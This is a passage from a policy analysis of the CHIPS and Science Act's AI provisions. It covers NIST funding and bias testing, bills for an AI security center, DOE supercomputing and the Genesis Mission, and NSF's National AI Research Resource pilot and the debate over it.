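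Section 10232 requires NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI, but it does not clearly require research on bias. Congress introduced the section's eight aims with "such as", which makes them examples rather than requirements. NIST could therefore concentrate on security and robustness and argue that it had complied.

The 2020 law and section 10226 are firmer. The law lists standards for bias testing as a separate part of NIST's mission, and section 10226 requires regular tests for bias in biometric products. Those tests have practical value whatever one thinks of diversity policy, because a false match can misidentify someone at a border crossing or in a police investigation. In 2019 NIST found that many face recognition algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

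### NIST's money

NIST's laboratories came closer to their authorized funding than NSF did, at least at first. The act authorized $979.1 million for FY 2023, and Congress appropriated $953 million. For FY 2024, Congress appropriated $1,080 million, more than the $1,047.6 million authorized.

The second figure, however, includes about $223 million in earmarks, which lawmakers direct to particular projects, mostly at universities and other organizations outside NIST. That left about $857 million for the agency's own laboratory programs, 18 percent below the ceiling.

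The ceiling then rises to $1,199.4 million for FY 2026 and $1,283.4 million for FY 2027. The act sets none of this money aside for AI. The 2020 law authorized $64 million specifically for NIST's AI work in FY 2021, rising to $93.7 million in FY 2025, according to the legal website PolicyRisk. Those authorizations have expired, and the 2022 act did not replace them.

For FY 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the laboratory ceiling, although NIST also pays for AI research elsewhere in its laboratories.

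### Putting the Center into law

Lieu and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516) in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 27, 2026. Title I would give the Center its own legal basis for six years and authorize $10 million for FY 2027. The Center would develop ways to measure the reliability, security and safety of AI systems, with advice from a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups.

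The bill would keep the Center's work voluntary. NIST could not force a company to hand over data, and no government agency could regulate a company using information that the company had shared with the Center. The duty to establish the Center would depend on Congress providing money.

Title I would also:

- require voluntary guidance on developing, releasing and assessing AI systems, including how to document training data
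- set up a website to help companies and agencies take part in international standards work
- authorize $5 million over five years for grants that cover up to half the cost of holding standards meetings in the United States

H.R. 8516 went to the House Science Committee and six others, and it does not appear to have advanced since. On June 25, 2026, the Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill by Obernolte to authorize $20 million a year for the Center through FY 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it after the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the figure later. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts the Center could hire.

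Neither bill appears to have become law. H.R. 8516 would also extend NIST's special hiring power, which is due to expire in August 2027, until August 2029.

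## Computing for AI research: the Department of Energy and the National AI Research Resource

When President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, the Department of Energy (DOE) had just built the world's fastest computer. In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had become the first machine officially ranked as exascale, meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. Scientists use such machines to simulate systems such as reactors and the climate, and much of the same hardware can train AI models.

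Frontier belongs to DOE's Office of Science, which funds physical science and runs large research facilities. Within that office, the Advanced Scientific Computing Research program (ASCR) pays for supercomputers and for research in mathematics and computer science. In section 10104, the U.S. Congress gave DOE four duties that involve AI:

- develop and carry out a strategy for machines beyond exascale, while continuing research on AI, scientific machine learning, quantum computing and other approaches
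- study computers that combine several kinds of processor
- support research on energy-efficient computing and data centers, including for AI
- issue guidance on avoiding harmful algorithmic bias in work on DOE's supercomputers, and make sure that its laboratories and outside users follow it

Scientific machine learning applies AI to problems that obey known physical laws. For example, a model might learn from thousands of slow simulations of a fusion reactor and then estimate the result of a new simulation in seconds. Combining different types of processors helps because a chip designed for neural networks is often poor at other calculations. Efficiency matters because the Frontier supercomputer already draws about 20 megawatts, so a machine ten times as fast and no more efficient would need about 200.

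All four duties are mandatory, but Congress set no separate funding amount for any of them. They were only partly new, since the 2020 AI Initiative Act had already required DOE to run an AI research program. Reports to Congress on the beyond-exascale strategy and on energy-efficient computing were due by August 9, 2023.

Section 10102 expands a list of Office of Science facilities to include "autonomous chemistry and materials synthesis and characterization facilities" that use AI. In such a laboratory, software proposes a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and instruments analyze the product. The software then uses the result to choose the next recipe. Section 10103 requires an initiative on engineered ecosystems that uses AI and new sensors. It also authorizes almost $120 million over five years for a highly automated laboratory to study microbes.

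### ASCR's money

Congress authorized $1.127 billion for ASCR for FY 2023, rising to $1.421 billion for FY 2027, or about $6.35 billion over five years. It appropriated $1.068 billion for FY 2023, 5 percent less than authorized, and $1.016 billion for FY 2024, 15 percent less. NSF's shortfalls in those years were 17 and 42 percent. A stopgap law then held the Office of Science at its FY 2024 total for all of FY 2025. If ASCR's share of that total did not change, its FY 2025 funding was about 20 percent less than authorized, compared with 46 percent less for NSF.

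Much of the difference comes from the ceilings, because Congress raised ASCR's by 6 percent a year and NSF's by almost a third in FY 2024 alone. ASCR's actual funding fell that year, partly because a large project to prepare software for exascale machines was ending.

Congress also appropriated about $164 million for ASCR's facilities in the Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed a week after the CHIPS and Science Act.

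Advocates of AI research still considered the total too small. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators, including Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, called for the federal government to spend $32 billion a year on nondefense AI by FY 2026. They also asked appropriators to fund the act's accounts that were "not yet fully funded, particularly those related to AI", according to AAU. SCSP (2024), a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology, also described the act as underfunded.

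### From section 10104 to the Genesis Mission

DOE has credited the 2022 act for some of its later work. In December 2024 it announced $179 million for three microelectronics research centers, which Congress had authorized in section 10731. Their research includes work on chips that use less energy, one of the aims of section 10104.

In 2024 DOE proposed a larger initiative for AI itself, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorize $2.4 billion a year for it, almost twice ASCR's entire ceiling, but Congress did not pass it. In October 2025 DOE announced several AI supercomputers that it would build with companies, including one at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia processors.

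President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Artificial Intelligence* page (2024) describes a single system that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI. Trump also told DOE to review its capacity for robotic experiments directed by AI, a subject related to the facilities in section 10102.

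Trump based the order on the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law, as is usual for such orders, rather than on section 10104. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that Congress needed to provide more money for science and pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission.

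DOE published a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges for the Genesis Mission in February 2026 (Zhang, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, 2026). In July it selected nearly 300 projects (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). In October it added six initial projects and twelve in a second phase, which brought the first-year total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The second-phase awards were worth $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

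These are counts of awards. It is too early to judge whether the projects will make scientists more productive, and "double" is hard to test without an agreed measure of productivity.

### Who pays for Genesis

Most of DOE's money for the mission comes from its regular appropriations, according to IFP, a science policy think tank. Some of it previously supported other work in the Office of Science. In July 2025, more than four months before the Genesis order, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law, provided $150 million for civilian AI research at DOE and another $115 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Trump did not directly request money for the mission in his FY 2027 budget.

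Companies have promised much larger amounts. At a summit in July 2026, Gil announced more than $250 million from DOE for research awards and more than $800 million from members of a public-private consortium, according to AIP. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that the companies' commitments had reached $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October. The contributors include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Credits are less flexible than cash because a laboratory can spend them only on the donor's products, at prices the donor sets.

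Whether Genesis takes money from other science is disputed. Almeida (2026), writing on a grant-software company's blog, reported that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their programs would lose about a third of their FY 2026 budgets, and attributed the cut to DOE's decision to move money to Genesis. Gil has rejected reports that the office is diverting research funds. The size of any shift is uncertain, but IFP's account makes some shift likely, because other work gets less if a new program draws on a roughly flat Office of Science budget.

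AIP's *The Week of June 9, 2025* (2025) reported that the administration wanted to cut the Office of Science's budget by 14 percent for FY 2026. At a later hearing that AIP covered, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, put the cut at 7 percent. Congress rejected the cut, according to Almeida.

The administration has kept favoring AI within a shrinking research budget. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the administration pledged the money in July 2026, while its senior science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of a larger federal research portfolio and could not replace other agencies' work.

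### Two NSF provisions on computing

Genesis concentrates on problems that DOE has chosen. University researchers working on other problems need another source of computing, and in 2022 Congress asked NSF to find out what computing they lacked.

Section 10360 required NSF to carry out or commission a study of AI research capacity at American universities. The study had to identify the universities that produce significant AI research and explain what makes that possible, including computing power, data, faculty and funding. It also had to suggest pilot programs and show how other universities could catch up. Congress wanted the study made public by August 9, 2023, and told NSF not to duplicate the work of the task force planning NAIRR.

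NSF does not appear to have published this study of research capacity. In the month it was due, Axios (2023) reported that NSF was still working on reports about the need for AI workers and universities' capacity to educate them. That description better fits the scholarship report under section 10313(d), which NSF published in 2024.

Section 10374 covers advanced computing in general and does not mention AI. NSF must ask applicants, where appropriate, to estimate how much computing their projects need, and publish a summary of the total every two years. It must also publish a five-year roadmap and tell Congress how much money would fully meet researchers' needs. These figures would help decide how large a national AI resource should be. But Congress specified no deadline for the first roadmap and no funding for the section's work apart from $38 million for a pilot program on secure computing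 at three universities.

### The plan for a national resource

Congress did not authorize the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the 2022 act. The NAIRR task force, whose members came from government, universities and private organizations, delivered its final plan in January 2023.

The task force proposed a network of resources in different locations, which researchers would reach through a single website. It would offer computing, data, software, places to test AI systems, and training. At least one machine would have to be able to train a model with a trillion parameters. Researchers and students at universities, nonprofits and government laboratories could use the network, as could small companies with federal research grants.

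The plan would have cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computing and other resources, in rounds of $750 million every two years so that the equipment would not all become outdated at once. An organization outside government would run the network for $55 million to $65 million a year, and independent evaluation would cost another $5 million a year. NSF would manage that organization's contract, and a committee of federal agencies would set the overall direction.

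Congress has not funded NAIRR on that scale. The table compares the plan with the version that existed in late 2026.

| | Task force plan, 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $2.6 billion over six years | No dedicated multiyear budget |
| Computing | New federal purchases every two years | Mostly existing public machines and private donations |
| Daily operation | An organization outside government | Two university supercomputing centers |
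| Legal basis | A program of its own at NSF | NSF's general powers |

### The pilot

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed NSF to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days, and NSF did so on January 24, 2024. Ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and other organizations joined at the start. DOE offered time on Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge. Microsoft contributed $20 million in cloud computing credits, and Nvidia contributed $30 million in computing and software.

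Researchers apply with a short proposal and, if reviewers approve it, receive time on a public machine or credits from one of the companies. A separate branch of the pilot, run by DOE and the National Institutes of Health, handles research that needs extra privacy and security, such as work with medical records. Teachers can also apply for resources for their classes.

The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of researchers and students (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). It was intended to last two years (Axios, 2024) but was still running in September 2026. Biden requested $30 million for it in his FY 2025 budget. The task force had planned to spend an average of more than $400 million a year.

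### From pilot to permanent program

On September 1, 2026, NSF announced an operations center to run NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego will operate it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. According to Jamison, the center will oversee the organizations that provide resources, run the website, train and help users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into a long-term system. The center resembles the operating organization in the 2023 plan but will have far fewer resources to manage.

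On August 4, NSF also introduced a $100 million program called State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. State and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will form partnerships to give researchers, students and teachers more computing power. The hubs address the same problem as section 10360, which is that a few universities have most of the resources needed for AI research. But NSF presented the program as a response to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a White House report from July 2026. Two weeks before introducing the hubs, NSF announced $83 million for scientific data systems to complement NAIRR and support the Genesis Mission.

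The act therefore had little to do with NAIRR's progress. The 2020 law produced the plan, Biden's order produced the pilot, and the Trump administration chose to continue it in its 2025 AI Action Plan. The act's influence on DOE is harder to rule out, because section 10104 and Genesis overlap considerably. But DOE had been building supercomputers and studying AI for years before 2022, and it would probably have continued without the section.

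The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR its own law, making it harder to close. Members of both parties first introduced the bill in 2023, and the House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a new version, H.R. 2385, in March 2025. The committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Senators introduced a companion bill, S. 4441, in April 2026, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law.

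The House bill would create a steering subcommittee under the White House science office and a management office within NSF (Executive Gov, 2025). The Senate bill would give NSF a year to establish NAIRR, according to a Congress Docket summary. The bill would place the management office in NSF's existing computing division, outside TIP. Both bills rely partly on contributed resources. Either bill would give NAIRR a legal basis but would not fund it.

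### Is public computing too small to matter?

Skeptics can argue that a national resource will always be too small for research on the most capable models, and that the money might do more good elsewhere. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its 2025 fiscal year, roughly thirty times what the task force wanted for six years.

Another criticism is that NAIRR could strengthen the companies it is supposed to balance. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study technology's effects on society, warned in 2021 that a public resource built on commercial clouds would make researchers more dependent on those clouds. The pilot's reliance on donated credits partly supports that warning, because a company can stop donating, and a researcher who has built a project around its tools may find it expensive to switch.

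NAIRR's supporters reply that it does not have to match industry. Obernolte argues that the tools to develop AI are "out of reach for most Americans" and that shared infrastructure would widen access. Other advocates, according to Legis1, say that NAIRR fills a gap that neither companies nor the government can fill alone. Most academic projects do not involve training a frontier model. A team that wants to detect crop disease in photographs, or find out why a model gives biased answers, may need dozens of processors for a few weeks. Researchers can also download the weights of strong open models and study them without paying to train their own.

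The skeptics are right about training the largest models, which universities could not have afforded even with the full $2.6 billion. The supporters have the better argument about the rest of AI research, though the pilot's figures are weak evidence for it. A count of 800 projects does not show what the researchers discovered, how many would have found computing elsewhere, or how many applicants NSF turned away. The summaries of computing needs that Congress required in section 10374 could help establish how many were turned away.
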